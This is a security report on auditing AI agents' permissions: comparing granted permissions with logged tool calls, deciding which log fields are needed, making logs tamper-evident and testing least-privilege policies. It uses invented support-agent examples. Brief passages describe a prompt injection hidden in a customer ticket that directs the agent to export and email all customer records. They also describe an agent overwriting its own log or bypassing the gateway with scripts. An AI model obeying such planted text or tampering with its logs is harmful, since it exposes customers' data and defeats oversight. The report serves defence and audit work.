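# Using AI agents' activity logs to find excess permissions and choose guardrails

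## What is AI security posture management, and when is an agent overprivileged?

AI security posture management (AI-SPM) is the ongoing review of an organisation's AI systems for insecure settings, such as an unencrypted model service, a training dataset open to the internet or an account with too many permissions. These systems now include AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating other software, with little or no human approval of individual steps. A common problem is a permission that the agent does not need for its work. Security staff can look for such permissions by comparing what the agent is allowed to do with the actions recorded in its activity log, and use the results to help decide which limits to put on it.

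### Agents, tools and permissions

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, which are functions the model can call to do things like search a mailbox, read a file or send a message. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a loop. The user states a task in ordinary language. The model picks a tool and fills in its inputs, the surrounding software runs the call and returns the result, and the model uses that result to pick its next call. If asked to find mentions of an event in recent emails and save a summary, an agent might search the mailbox, open several messages and write a text file, a sequence that no programmer wrote in advance.

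A permission is the right to perform one kind of action on some set of resources. For example, permission to read customer records is separate from permission to change them. The agent's policy is the set of enforced rules that determine which actions it may take, on which resources, and under which conditions. If the agent's database account lacks the right to delete records, that restriction is part of the policy because it holds whatever text the model produces. A line in the agent's instructions asking it not to delete records doesn't count, because the model may fail to follow it.

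Permissions belong to an identity, and an agent may have its own account or use the account of the person it works for. Michael Scott, head of information security at the data-security company Immuta, says in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* that the first thing he wants to know about any agent is which kind of account it uses. An agent that uses a person's account can reach everything that person can, including systems the person didn't intend it to use for the task.

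### From cloud settings to AI systems

In security, "posture" means readiness to mitigate attacks, according to Cloudflare's *What is cloud security posture management (CSPM)?*. The word came into product names through cloud computing. TechTarget's *cloud security posture management (CSPM)* credits the research firm Gartner with coining "cloud security posture management" for tools that compare a company's cloud environment with a set of best practices and known risks. Nguyen (2019), in *Cloud Security Posture Management*, still described them as a relatively new class of tools.

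Data security posture management came next, and Gartner first identified it in its 2022 survey of data-security technologies, according to IBM's *What is data security posture management (DSPM)?* Security Today's *Concentric AI Included in Newly Created Data Security Posture Management Category* (2022) gives the survey's definition, which covers where sensitive data is, who has access to it and how it has been used. The definition therefore already included both the access held and the access used, a year before anyone sold the AI version as AI-SPM, as far as public records of product launches show.

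The security company Wiz (2023) used the term "AI security posture management" for a product it launched on 16 November 2023, and SiliconANGLE's *Wiz adds AI security to its cloud protection line* (2023) covered the launch the same day. This is an early use of the term, but Wiz may not have invented it. In its launch post, Wiz promised an inventory of AI services, so that security teams could find the ones developers had started without telling them. It also promised to check for insecure settings (such as an unencrypted model endpoint or a notebook with a public internet address), search for sensitive training data, and analyze how an attacker might reach any of these. The list covered cloud services and datasets but didn't mention AI agents.

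Vendors have since defined the term differently, as NHIMG's glossary entry *AI-SPM* notes. Palo Alto Networks' *What Is AI Security Posture Management (AI-SPM)?* covers models, data and infrastructure. Tenable's *AI security posture management (AI-SPM)* adds excessive entitlements (excess permissions) but still centres on AI resources in the cloud. Microsoft's *AI security posture management* describes a part of the company's cloud-posture plan that covers generative AI applications, while Microsoft's security documentation lists "agent security posture management" as a separate capability. Google Cloud sells similar work as "AI Protection". In August, Gartner (2026) forecast that spending on securing AI would rise from $2.8 billion in 2026 to $4.8 billion in 2027. Its breakdown listed application security, usage control, governance platforms and gateways, but had no separate line for AI-SPM.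 Buyers therefore cannot tell from the AI-SPM label alone whether a product examines agents' permissions.

Two descriptions from 2026 are closer to the subject of this report. Microsoft (2026) centres agent posture on understanding what each agent can do and what it connects to. Patel (2026), in *AI Agent Posture Management*, asks what data an agent can access and what data it actually uses. He argues that identity controls alone cannot answer this because they don't show how sensitive the data is. Patel gives no measurements, but his question is the right one, and it applies to every other kind of action too.

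AI-SPM has the same broad meaning here as in the opening paragraph, but the relevant part is comparing agents' permissions with their logged activity. The review has to continue after launch because agents change, and a one-time check would miss those changes. In a talk that Gartner (2026) summarised in June, the analyst Dennis Xu warned that an agent can update itself while running, which he called "posture drift".

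### Least privilege

The standard for judging permissions is the principle of least privilege, which is much older than language models. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It holds that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine if someone misuses a privilege. They compared the principle to the military rule of "need to know". They offered all eight principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and considered a violation a symptom of possible trouble that calls for careful review.

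An agent is overprivileged, then, when it holds permissions that its tasks do not need. Applying that definition means keeping three sets apart:

- **Granted permissions (G)** are everything the policy allows.
- **Used permissions (U)** are those the logs show the agent exercising during the observation period, the stretch of activity under study.
- **Needed permissions (N)** are those without which the agent cannot complete its tasks.

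The excess is G minus N. The trouble is that N appears in no file. An analyst can read G from the policy and U from the logs (provided the logs record enough), and so can compute G minus U, the permissions that the agent holds and did not use. This is an estimate of the excess, and it goes wrong in two ways. The agent may have used a permission it could have done without, in which case real excess is missing from the list. Or it may need a permission for a task that did not come up during the observation period, in which case the list contains something that ought to stay. In numbers of permissions:

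unused = excess − (used but not needed) + (granted and needed, but not yet used)

The two errors push the count in opposite directions, so the total can come out exactly right while the list names the wrong permissions.

### An invented example

In this hypothetical example, a company gave 12 permissions to an agent that answers customer-support tickets. The agent carried out 1,000 tasks over 60 days.

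| Permission | Tasks that used it |
|---|---:|
| Read ticket | 1,000 |
| Reply to ticket | 940 |
| Read customer record | 780 |
| Read billing history | 410 |
| Query database | 150 |
| Issue refund | 62 |
| Email any address | 35 |
| Edit customer record | 0 |
| Write to database | 0 |
| Delete customer record | 0 |
| Create API key | 0 |
| Export all customers | 0 |

An API key is a credential that gives a program access to a service, so permission to create keys is permission to grant access.

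The agent used seven of its twelve permissions, but the five it didn't use aren't necessarily the excess ones. Suppose the company must erase a customer's data on request, and nobody asked during those 60 days. Then the agent needs "delete customer record" even though it never used it. Suppose also that everything the agent looked up by querying the database was already in the customer record. Then it doesn't need "query database", even though it used it. The excess would still be five permissions, but they would be "query database" and the other four unused ones. The table doesn't show whether either supposition is true. Checking the first requires knowing the company's duties, and checking the second requires testing whether the agent can do the same work without the permission.

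The permissions an agent needs also depend on how much of its work we consider. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a browser agent asked to comment on a specific issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. Least privilege for that task is permission to open that issue and write in its comment box, and nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser session. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the set of permissions the agent needs changes.

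The support agent, by contrast, holds its permissions all the time, so even a policy that grants only what the whole job requires can grant more than almost every task needs. The table adds up to 3,377 permission uses across 1,000 tasks, so the average task used about 3.4 of the 12 permissions. Removing the five unused permissions would still leave seven available in every task, and the permission to issue refunds would go unused in 938 of the 1,000 tasks.

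A single permission can also be broader than the agent needs. "Email any address" lets the agent email anyone, but 35 tasks may have required very few addresses. A table that records only whether the agent used a permission will not show this excess.

### Why excess matters more for an agent

An ordinary phone app generally does a fixed set of things. Its developer declares its permissions in advance, and an analyst can inspect the code to find out which ones it uses and why. An unneeded permission that appears nowhere in the code will usually go unused unless an attacker manages to run their own code inside the app.

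With an agent, the analyst has no such code to inspect. Christodorescu and colleagues write that the model in effect writes many programs on the fly, one for each task, and that agents typically have access to all their tools whether or not the current task needs them. An agent can therefore use any permission it has been granted with a single tool call. The support agent has not exported the customer list in its last 1,000 tasks, but nothing in its construction rules out an export on the next one. The paper quotes OpenAI's documentation, which advises users to enable only the connectors that the current task needs. This means applying least privilege by hand, and it relies on users who may have no security training.

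An outsider can also direct the agent's actions through prompt injection, which is text placed in material the agent reads to make it follow the outsider's instructions. The support agent reads tickets, and anyone can write a ticket. An attacker could end one with an instruction to export all customers and email the file to a given address, without stealing a password or exploiting a flaw in the company's software. If the model complies, it makes two tool calls that the policy permits. Removing the export permission would prevent this export, but the ticket could still cause other harm.

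Developers train models to ignore instructions in the material they read, but Christodorescu and colleagues consider the results best-effort heuristics that attackers have repeatedly beaten. They also point out that useful agents have to take some direction from what they read. An agent follows a tool's documentation to call the tool, and an agent summarising one issue may rightly go on to a second that the first depends on. Even a model that followed no planted instructions could still copy a harmful value from a planted example into a tool's inputs. The researchers conclude that any defence needs least-privilege access control, along with other layers of protection.

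Their own cases support both points. They describe 11 attacks on commercial agents and AI applications, and identify a breach of least privilege in six and a failure to control where information came from or went in all 11. They chose the cases as illustrations, so these counts don't show how often excess permissions matter in practice. The cases do suggest that removing excess permissions leaves much of the security problem unsolved. For example, the support agent needs permission to read customer records and reply to tickets, and those two permissions are enough for it to send one customer's details to another.

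An agent can cause harm without an attacker. It can misread a request, or choose a drastic way to do something harmless, while correctly signed in to an account that has permission to act. Scott thinks this makes excess permissions in agents a different problem from excess permissions in employees, who tend to collect access slowly as they change roles. An agent may work for several people with different rights, pass part of a task to another agent, or reach its goal by a route nobody foresaw when granting the permissions. Scott bases this on his experience at a company that sells data-access controls, and gives no figures. Even without figures, it is clear that a login check establishes only which account is acting, so an agent deleting the wrong customer's record passes the check as easily as one deleting the right record.

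## What do the logs have to record?

To write "62" beside "issue refund" in the table of the support agent's permissions, an analyst has to know that this agent made the calls, that the policy allowed them, that the payment system carried them out, and that they belonged to 62 separate tasks. Debugging logs often lack some of this information.

### What each item is for

The analysis needs ten items for every tool call.

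| Item | What an analyst can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Agent's identity and version | Separate one agent's activity from another's, or see that a permission fell out of use when the developer changed the agent |
| Person or agent it acts for | Check whether the requester had a right to what the agent did |
| Task | Count tasks instead of calls, and see which permissions one job uses together |
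| Tool name | Work out which permission the agent exercised |
| Inputs | See whether a narrower permission would have been enough, such as refunds up to $100 |
| Resource touched | Limit a permission to particular records, folders or tables |
| Allowed or denied | Separate use of a permission from attempts that the policy blocked |
| Outcome | Tell an action that took effect from one that failed |
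| Approval | Separate what the agent did alone from what a person agreed to |
| Policy in force at that moment | Tell a permission the agent left unused from one it did not yet hold |

The tool name is often not enough to identify the permission. If the support agent reads from the database and writes to it through a single tool, only the inputs show whether a call was a read or a write. Even the inputs may not identify the resource. For example, an agent can pass a ticket number to a tool that then opens the record of the customer who wrote the ticket.

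Denied calls don't count as use, but they are worth keeping. Several in a row may mean that the agent lacks a permission it needs, that the model has misinterpreted its task, or that someone has planted an instruction in a ticket.

The policy in force is easy to overlook because it can change while the agent stays the same. Suppose the company granted "export all customers" on day 50 of the 60. The zero in the table would then cover only 10 days without use, and an analyst who compared the logs with today's policy wouldn't notice. AWS's guidance on agents, *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews*, recommends automatically detecting changes to agents' policies. The detection is mainly meant to alert security staff quickly, but a dated record of each change also lets an analyst work out what the agent could do on any given day.

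### One refund in three logs

These items rarely sit in one place. The agent software can write a trace of the task. The tool can keep its own log, or a gateway can do so for many tools at once (a gateway is a program that stands between agents and tools and passes on or refuses each call). The system that the tool reaches usually has an audit log as well. Suppose the support agent refunds $40 to the customer who wrote ticket 5107. The three records, again invented, might look like this:

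| | Agent software's trace | Gateway log | Payment system's audit log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace ID | 7c1e | 7c1e | – |
| Who acted | support-agent, version 3.2 | support-agent | account "svc-support" |
| For whom | customer 3391 | customer 3391 | – |
| Task | ticket 5107 | – | – |
| Action | called issue_refund | allowed issue_refund | created refund |
| Inputs | – | order 8812, $40 | order 8812, $40 |
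| Policy | – | version 14, rule "refunds under $100" | – |
| Result | no error | refund R-2093 accepted | R-2093, $40 paid |

Only the agent's trace shows why the refund happened. A trace can include instructions, retrieved documents, tool results, memory operations and messages between agents, according to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do. But the agent software can record only the steps that pass through it. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the script may contact the payment system without producing a tool-call record.

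The gateway is the best place to record the policy decision because it makes that decision, but it misses any call that doesn't pass through it. The payment system's log includes every refund, even those that bypass the gateway, but identifies only the account used to request each one.

CloudTrail, which records activity in Amazon's cloud, belongs to this last group. AWS recommends it for checking which permissions an agent's role has used. It covers calls to Amazon's own services, so if the payment system belongs to another company, CloudTrail might record that the refund tool fetched its payment key but nothing about the refund.

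A shared identifier, called a trace ID, links the records. The agent software creates it when the task begins and attaches it to every request, and the gateway copies it into its own log. Many tools communicate with agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to pkg.go.dev's *mcp* (2026), the documentation for a library that records MCP calls, the trace ID travels in a metadata field of the request, so that the records on both sides form a single trace.

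In the example, the trace ID stops at the gateway because the payment system has nowhere to put it. The refund number appears in both logs, so the analyst can use it to match the records. Without it, the analyst would have to match them by time and amount, which fails when two customers get $40 back in the same minute. It would be better for the refund tool to write the trace ID into a reference field that the payment system stores. It also helps to record the ticket number, because a task that waits overnight for a person's approval may resume under a new trace ID.

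A group within Kubernetes, a project for running software across many machines, has proposed a format for such joined records. In an example from Kube Agentic Networking's *Observability in Agentic Networking*, an agent calls a tool named "delete_customer_data" and the gateway refuses because no rule allows the deletion. The records from the agent, the gateway and the policy check all carry the same trace ID, but the agent software gives the tool call the status "OK" while the gateway records a "forbidden" error. An analyst who read only the agent's record would conclude that the agent had deleted a customer's data.

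The record of the policy check is also easy to misread. One field gives the action taken, here "deny", and another gives the outcome, here "success". The outcome is "success" because the check ran properly, even though it refused the call. Anyone who read "success" as permission would count every correct refusal as a permitted action.

Two other details in the proposal help with permissions. The proposal distinguishes a refusal under a specific rule from a refusal because no rule allowed the call. An explicit rule reflects somebody's decision, while a refusal by default may only mean that nobody foresaw the need. It also keeps the same trace ID when an agent responds to a refusal by trying different inputs or another tool, so three attempts at one refund count as one task.

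### The OpenTelemetry conventions

Companies that run agents from several suppliers need the records in a common format. The main candidate comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines names and structures for records of what software does. Its conventions for AI cover several of the ten items but leave out the ones most specific to permissions.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* (a "span" is the record of one operation) has fields for the agent's ID, name and version, and for the conversation. One conversation can include several tasks. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has a separate record for the tool call, with fields for the tool's name, the call's ID and the type of any error. It also has fields for the call's inputs and results, but the software leaves them empty unless somebody turns them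 on. The tool-call record has no field for the agent's ID, so an analyst has to get that from the agent's record in the same trace.

The list of tools available to the agent is optional too, and OpenTelemetry advises against recording it by default because it can be large. The list can help explain why a tool is missing from the logged calls, since the agent can't call a tool that was never available to it. It doesn't show the full policy, because the gateway may forbid some uses of an available tool.

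Neither document has a field for the requester, the allow or deny decision, a person's approval or the policy in force. A newsletter from the vendor TinyFish attributes this to the conventions' purpose, which is to show a developer which version of an agent ran and where it broke. An auditor also needs to know who authorised the agent and whether it stayed within its limits. The Kubernetes group proposes its allow and deny fields as additions to OpenTelemetry for the same reason. Until such fields become standard, each company has to add its own.

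The conventions are also unfinished. According to Greptime (2026), a vendor that tracked the releases, version 1.38 added the details of tool calls and version 1.39 added the MCP conventions, but everything was still labelled "Development" in May 2026. The official page now has only a notice, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, directing readers to a separate repository. TrueFoundry, another vendor, reports that this repository still has the "Development" label and is evolving independently.

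Field names can differ from one agent to the next. OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing recording software to keep writing the old format (version 1.36 or earlier) unless the user chooses the new one. Greptime notes that version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's supplier, and the Kubernetes group's examples still use the old name. A company that counts tool calls across its agents should store the format's version with the records and convert them to a common format before counting.

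### Who acted, and for whom?

A log can have every field filled in and still fail to identify the agent, because several agents may share one account. Suppose a support agent and a billing agent both use "svc-support", which holds 12 permissions. The support agent uses seven of them and the billing agent uses six, with four in common. The audit log shows nine permissions in use (7 + 6 − 4) and three unused, but the support agent left five unused and the billing agent left six. A permission looks unused only if no agent on the account used it, so each additional agent can hide more of the excess.

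Letting an agent use a person's account causes a similar problem. If an employee issues refunds by hand and her agent uses the same login, the payment system records both under her name. Her refunds then make it look as if the agent needs permission to issue them. If the agent deletes the wrong record, the log shows that she deleted it.

Both arrangements are common. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals about how their organisations identify agents. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that 43% used shared or generic service accounts, 31% let agents act under a human user's identity, and 36% gave an agent a dedicated identity. Respondents could report more than one arrangement, and 12% weren't sure. Most organisations could not clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's.

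Even when each agent has its own account, the log must also record who asked the agent to act. An article in The Hacker News by the vendor Wing Security gives the example of a marketing agent with broad access to customer data. A new employee with deliberately narrow access asks it to analyse why customers leave, and gets details about specific customers that he could not have opened himself. The data platform's log attributes the query to the agent, which had permission to make it, so without a record of who asked, a reviewer could not tell that the agent had given someone access he lacked.

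Under the Kubernetes proposal, each request carries a user ID and an agent ID. A faulty or compromised program could attach the wrong IDs, so the gateway should check them against a login it has verified itself before recording them as fact.

Sub-agents, which do part of a task for another agent, make the chain longer. Suppose the support agent stops issuing refunds and asks a payments agent to issue them instead. Its refund count falls to zero, and the company can rightly remove its refund permission. But a planted instruction in a ticket can still produce a refund, because the payments agent acts on the support agent's request. If the payments agent's log names only the immediate caller, it won't show which customer's ticket started the task once a third agent joins the chain. The log therefore needs to record both the immediate caller and the original requester. Trace records provide the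 structure for this, since each one can carry the shared trace ID and the ID of the step that led to it.

This works only if every agent passes the identifiers on, and an outside supplier's agent may not. Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 900 senior technology leaders in the US and UK, reports that 97% run agents that call other agents, 40% connect to other organisations' agents, and only 17% give each agent its own identity. Gravitee sells software for managing agents, so it benefits from alarming answers, but sub-agents would be common even if the true figure were much lower than 97%.

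### Missing, altered and expired records

Companies often keep only a sample of their traces to save storage. A sample is enough to measure how fast an agent responds, but it makes rarely used permissions look unused. If a company keeps a random 10% of tasks, a permission used in k tasks is missing from the sample with probability 0.9^k. That probability is about 0.15% for the 62 refunds, 73% for a permission used in three tasks, and 90% for one used in a single task. Some rarely used permissions are still needed, such as the one for deleting a customer's record on request. The company can sample the bulky records of the model's text, but it should keep a short record of every tool call.

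An agent should not be able to change its own log. If it can run code on the machine that stores the log, it may overwrite the log by mistake or because an attacker told it to. The simplest protection is to send each entry immediately to a separate system where the agent's account can add entries but can't edit or delete them.

A company can also make tampering detectable by chaining the records. The logging system computes a fingerprint for each record from its content and the previous fingerprint:

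hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the i-th record and H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short code, or fingerprint, that changes if the input changes. If someone edits record 500, the fingerprints for that record and every later one no longer match. An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute all the fingerprints, so the company has to keep a recent one somewhere else. Chaining can't reveal a call that nobody logged, or a record that was false when the software wrote it.

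Wang and colleagues found that few of the works they reviewed reported tamper-evident traces. They chose those works by following citations from 15 starting points, and they caution that such systems may exist even if their tables don't include them. Comparing the logs with one another is easier than making them tamper-evident, and it catches different faults. If a refund appears in the payment system without a matching gateway record, the gateway failed to log it, the agent bypassed the gateway, or somebody else used the account.

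The company must keep all three logs for at least the observation period, whose length the next section discusses. If the payment system keeps records for a year but the gateway deletes its records after 30 days, the analyst can tell that older refunds happened but not which policy allowed them. AWS recommends long-term storage that analysts can query, so that each access review can use records of past activity.

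### Inputs and personal data

The inputs are the most revealing part of a tool call and the part most likely to contain personal data. To find out whether the support agent needs permission to email any address, an analyst has to know which addresses it used. Storing every email in full would provide those addresses, but it would also copy customers' correspondence into a log that many engineers may be able to read.

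OpenTelemetry gives three options for handling the text that goes into and out of the model. The default is to record none of it. The second is to put the text in the trace, which suits testing, or production systems whose storage complies with privacy rules. The third, which the documentation recommends for production systems that handle sensitive data, is to keep the text in separate storage with its own access controls and put only a reference in the trace. The documentation also recommends uploading the text to separate storage even when sampling discards the trace, so a company that keeps 10% of its traces could still be storing all of its customers' messages.

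Permission analysis often doesn't need the full text. For an email, the log could record whether the recipient was the customer who wrote the ticket, the domain of the address and whether there was an attachment. For a refund, the order number and amount would be enough. The Kubernetes group gives an example in which a gateway blocks an email containing a social security number and a credit card number. The record lists the types of data the gateway found and the part of the message they were in but omits the numbers, so an analyst can still see why the gateway blocked the email.

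This approach requires the company to decide in advance which facts it will want. If the recipient's domain wasn't recorded, the analyst can't recover it later. A reasonable compromise is to keep these facts for the whole observation period and the full inputs for a much shorter time, with access only for investigators.

Privacy rules do limit monitoring in practice. The security vendor Trellix surveyed 600 chief information security officers at companies with more than 1,000 employees. When asked about barriers to detecting insider incidents, 46% named privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring, the most common answer, according to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026). The question covered employees as well as agents, so the figure doesn't measure how often these limits stop companies from logging agents' inputs.

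### How many organisations can audit their agents?

Many security teams overestimate what they can see. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reported in October 2026 on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. In the survey, 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The article doesn't name a sponsor. The only person it quotes works for the security vendor Illumio, and he recommends limiting agents from outside, which is close to what Illumio sells.

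Other surveys found similar gaps. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 68% of respondents had high confidence in their visibility into agents, yet 82% had discovered agents they didn't know about in the past year. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that 46% of organisations could not easily produce a complete audit trail of one agent's last 30 days. In Gravitee's survey, only one in eight respondents could fully reconstruct what an agent did 30 days ago.

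All of these figures are self-reported, and the questions differ too much to average the results. The 49% may well be too high, since respondents only had to say they could audit every action, without demonstrating it. A company can test itself by picking a refund from last month's payment log and trying to find the agent that issued it, the person who requested it, and the rule that allowed it.

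## How are unused permissions found, and how much history is enough?

Analysts find unused permissions by subtracting the used permissions (U) from the granted ones (G). This method assumes that a policy should allow only what the logs show being used over some period, such as 90 days. *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, a paper on tightening policies in Amazon's cloud, relies on the same assumption. The subtraction is easy, but the result depends on how finely the analyst divides up the permissions and how long a period the logs cover.

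### The procedure

The analyst first expands the policy into single permissions, because policies usually grant access through roles, groups and wildcards. For example, "all actions on customer records" becomes read, edit, delete and export. *CreepScope* (2026), a study of the access that agents keep after they have finished using it, defines a single permission by its tool, operation, resource and scope. It also separates the permissions a policy grants from those an agent can reach through its credentials. If the support agent can read a file containing an administrator's password, it can reach many more permissions than its policy grants.

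This list can change without anyone at the company editing it. Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* notes that Google regularly adds permissions to its ready-made roles and removes others. The analyst therefore has to expand the policy into a new list at every review.

Next, the analyst reduces the log to a list of the permissions used. They drop the denied calls, work out which permissions each remaining call used, and keep one line per permission with a count and the date of last use. One action can use several permissions. For example, editing a virtual machine in Google's web console also uses the permission to view it, because the page displays the current settings. If the log recorded only the edit, the analyst would wrongly list the viewing permission as unused.

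Then comes the subtraction. For the support agent, it leaves the five permissions that none of the 1,000 tasks used.

Before marking a permission "unused", an analyst should also check whether the logs would have shown its use. For example, an identity in Amazon's cloud needs the PassRole permission to hand a role to a service, but AWS doesn't track that action in the information it gives customers about past use. An analyst who finds no record of PassRole there should mark it "unknown" instead.

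### How detail changes the answer

The analyst gets five of 12 by counting actions, but would get a different answer at another level of detail. Suppose the agent's 12 permissions belong to seven tools, one each for tickets, customer records, billing history, refunds, the database, email and API keys. Suppose also that the agent queried three of the database's 40 tables.

| What the analyst counts | Granted | Used | Unused |
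|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tools | 7 | 6 | 1 (14%) |
| Actions | 12 | 7 | 5 (42%) |
| Actions, with the database split by table | 90 | 9 | 81 (90%) |

The last row replaces "query database" and "write to database" with 40 permissions each. The agent and its log are the same in all three rows, so a percentage of unused permissions means little unless we know what the analyst counted. For example, *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis of several clouds, which found that identities used only 1% of their permissions. That figure would probably have been much higher if the vendor had counted whole services instead of single actions.

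An agent may also use only some of the input values that a permission allows. The policy allows refunds under $100, so if the largest of the 62 refunds was $45, part of that permission went unused. "Email any address" covers an unlimited number of addresses, so the used share can't be given as a percentage. Microsoft's *Reducing overprivileged permissions and apps* calls this kind of excess permission "reducible", meaning that a weaker alternative would still do the job, and calls an app overprivileged if it holds a reducible or unused permission.

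*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues for applying least privilege at more levels, including how much data a tool returns to the model and how much access a sub-agent inherits. For example, the support agent might open a full customer record to find one phone number, but the log would show an ordinary read.

A policy can be too detailed. The agent read customer records in 780 tasks, and a policy limited to exactly those customers would fail as soon as a new customer wrote in. Splitting a permission into narrower ones also leaves fewer recorded uses of each. A sensible level of detail is one at which past use helps predict what the next task will need. For customer records this might be "the customer who wrote the ticket", and for the database it is probably the table.

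### What the cloud providers' tools report

The large cloud providers find unused permissions for their customers. AWS shows when an identity last tried to use each service, and AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub* describes a daily check that lists unused roles, passwords, access keys and permissions. Google Cloud compares the permissions an identity holds with those it used, and recommends a smaller role if one fits. Microsoft retired its dedicated product on 1 November 2025 (Dadzie, 2025, *Important change announcement*), but still offers this kind of analysis in Defender for Cloud, both for people and for the accounts that software runs under. The table gives the new rules Microsoft announced in December 2025.

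| Tool | History it uses | What it leaves out or adds |
|---|---|---|
| AWS last-accessed information | At least 400 days for services in most regions | Counts denied attempts as activity |
| AWS Security Hub | 90 days, which customers can't change | Closes a finding once the identity uses the permission |
| Google Cloud role recommendations | At most 90 days | Keeps some unused permissions that a model predicts the identity will need; skips roles granted under conditions |
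| Microsoft Defender for Cloud | 90 days, up from 45 | Doesn't judge identities less than 90 days old to be inactive |

Like CloudTrail, these tools cover only the provider's own services. Even there, AWS gives action-level information only for management actions, such as creating a server or deleting an account, and not for data events, such as reading a stored file. If an agent reads files all day, AWS will show that it uses the storage service, but not whether it has ever used its permission to delete files. Many agents mostly read and change data, so the company needs its own tool or gateway logs to track those actions.

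Counting denied attempts causes a different error, because it can make a service look active when the agent has never successfully used it. For example, if a planted instruction makes an agent try to reach a service and a company-wide rule blocks the request, the attempt still updates the date of last access. AWS refers customers to the full CloudTrail logs to see which requests succeeded.

Microsoft's revised rules for finding inactive identities leave out "serverless and compute identities" on AWS, which are accounts attached to programs and machines. An agent running on AWS may well use one of these accounts, in which case the rules would not flag it as inactive.

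Google uses a prediction model to try to correct the result of subtracting used permissions from granted ones. If many identities that use permissions A and B also use C, Google may recommend keeping C for an identity that has used only A and B. The model also takes into account which permissions Google's own roles group together and how similar their names are in meaning. This could keep a permission that the agent will need next month, but it could also keep one that the agent will never need, because the model learns from patterns across Google's customers and not from this agent's duties.

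The common figure is 90 days of history, which is also the default for the AWS analyzer that customers set up themselves. Google lets customers receive recommendations for a project after 30 or 60 days but warns that they may be less accurate. Measuring any loss of accuracy requires checking a policy against later activity.

### Testing a policy against later activity

Sanders and Yue (2019), in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, did this with the logs of people using Amazon's cloud. They treat a policy as a prediction. An algorithm builds the policy from the logs of an observation period, and the researchers then compare it with the logs of the operation period that follows immediately. Each permission falls into one of four groups:

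| | Exercised or attempted later | Not exercised later |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy grants it** | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| **Policy denies it** | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

A false positive is an over-privilege error, because the policy granted something nobody went on to use. A false negative is an under-privilege error, because the policy denied something somebody later called for. Two rates summarise them:

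TPR = TP / (TP + FN)

FPR = FP / (FP + TN)

The true positive rate (TPR) is 1 when the policy grants every permission people later need. The false positive rate (FPR) is 0 when people use every permission the policy grants.

Suppose the company removes the support agent's five unused permissions. Over the next 60 days the agent makes 5,000 calls. Of these, 4,998 succeed and use six of the seven remaining permissions. The other two are attempts to delete a customer's record after erasure requests, and the policy denies both. The TPR is 4,998/5,000, or 0.9996. One granted permission goes unused, and the agent never tries to use four of the five removed ones, so the FPR is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2.

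The agent failed at every erasure request it received, even though the TPR looks excellent. Sanders and Yue count true positives and false negatives by event, so a permission used thousands of times outweighs one used twice. If we count permissions instead, the policy granted six of the seven the agent needed, or 86%. A company that cares about rare tasks should calculate both figures.

The data came from a software company that used 77 of Amazon's services, and covered 4.7 million events by 38 users over 16 months, starting in March 2017. The company had an "allow all" style of policy, which makes the test more reliable because the logs show what people did when they were restricted very little. Under a tight policy, some needs don't appear in the logs. For example, an agent that has lost a tool can't call it, so there may be no denied call to count.

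The algorithm looks for frequent patterns in the logs and turns them into rules, and the researchers could adjust how heavily it penalised over-privilege. Plotting TPR against FPR across these settings gives a curve, and the area under it is 1 for a method that makes no errors. They repeated the test with different amounts of history:

| Days of history | Area under the curve |
|---:|---:|
| 7 | 0.9963 |
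| 15 | 0.9985 |
| 30 | 0.9993 |
| 45 | 0.9991 |
| 60 | 0.9987 |

The score was highest at 30 days, though all five scores were close. Sanders and Yue explain that a longer observation period gives the algorithm more permissions to grant, which generally raises both rates. They used 30 days for most of their other experiments, partly because longer periods took more computing time.

An agent may need more than 30 days of history. The event-weighted TPR gives little weight to rarely needed permissions, which a longer history is meant to capture. The algorithm also does more than subtract unused permissions, because its rules can cover requests that nobody has made before if they resemble past ones. In a separate comparison, Sanders and Yue tested a simpler method that grants the permissions exercised during the observation period, which are the ones subtraction leaves in place. It scored 0.9269,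 against 0.9973 for the rule-finding algorithm. With 30 days of history, the algorithm correctly granted more than the simpler method did with 120.

In the same paper, active users performed an average of 66 different actions in the first month and 168 over all 16 months. The comparison is rough because the group of users changed in between. Even so, a policy that allowed only the actions people had performed in one month would have left out much of what they did later.

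### Are agents as regular as other software?

Sanders and Yue left out every event generated by a non-human account. These accounts, they write, behaved so consistently that good policies were easy to derive directly from the logs. A nightly backup program, for instance, makes the same calls every night, so a week of logs may show everything it will ever do. Agents also run under non-human accounts, but they may not behave as consistently.

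Some evidence suggests that it isn't. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks and compared the tools they chose, the order of the calls and the inputs across the 1,140 traces. The inputs were 28% less consistent on ambiguous tasks than on clearly structured ones, and 60% of the divergence between runs began in the first two steps. Customers' tickets are often ambiguous, so the support agent is likely to vary too.

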